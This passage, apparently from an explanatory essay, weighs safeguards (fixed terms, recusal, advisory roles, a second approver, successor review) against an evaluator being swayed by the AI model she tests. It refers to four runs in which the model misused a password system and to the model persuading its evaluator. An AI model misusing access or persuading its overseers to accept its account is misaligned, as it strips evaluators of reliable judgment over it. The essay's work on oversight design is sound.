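| A second approver with no contact with the model | Persuasion by the model | Her knowledge and her vote | Slower decisions by someone who knows less |
| Review by a successor | The wish to protect past decisions | Her full authority until the handover | Too late for decisions nobody can reverse |

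A fixed term would do little about the four password runs if they turned up in the evaluator's third month, when she would hardly have had time to grow attached and would still have months left in her term. It would help more in her second year, when she might no longer find such runs strange, and it would not require anyone to detect her attachment first.

Recusal would apply to the four runs immediately, because the evaluator signed the assessment of an earlier version and her signature is on file. The company could give that one decision to someone else and leave her in charge of the remaining tests. But it has to be selective about its grounds for recusal, because recusing everyone who trusts a system would leave only the people who doubt it.

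An advisory role without a vote suits an evaluator who is fond of the model and knows it better than anyone else. She would explain the runs, and a colleague would decide what to do about them. The colleague should be able to order a new test whenever her advice seems to conflict with the raw records, so that he doesn't have to rely on her account.

A second approver is the best protection against a persuasive model, as long as the model's arguments don't reach her. This is hard to arrange because the evaluator may have accepted the model's explanation and may repeat it to the approver in different words. A one-page memo would at least contain fewer claims than a long conversation. The approver should also form a view from the records before she reads the memo. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the habit of seeking support for a first impression as a challenge for people who judge work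 with help from an AI that is usually right.

The approver can make up for some of her ignorance by talking to people instead of the model. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that a company's employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An engineer who knows how the password system works may be more useful to her than explanations from the model that misused it.

An evaluator who knows a successor will rerun her tests has a reason to report the four runs before he arrives. But the successor needs the same version of the model, which outsiders can't always get. OpenAI withdrew the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its developer service in February 2026 and had not released a fixed copy by the time Wu wrote, so an outside successor could not have repeated a predecessor's tests on that version.

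None of these options helps much if everyone at the company has the same financial stake, or if each new evaluator reads the transcripts with the same AI tool.
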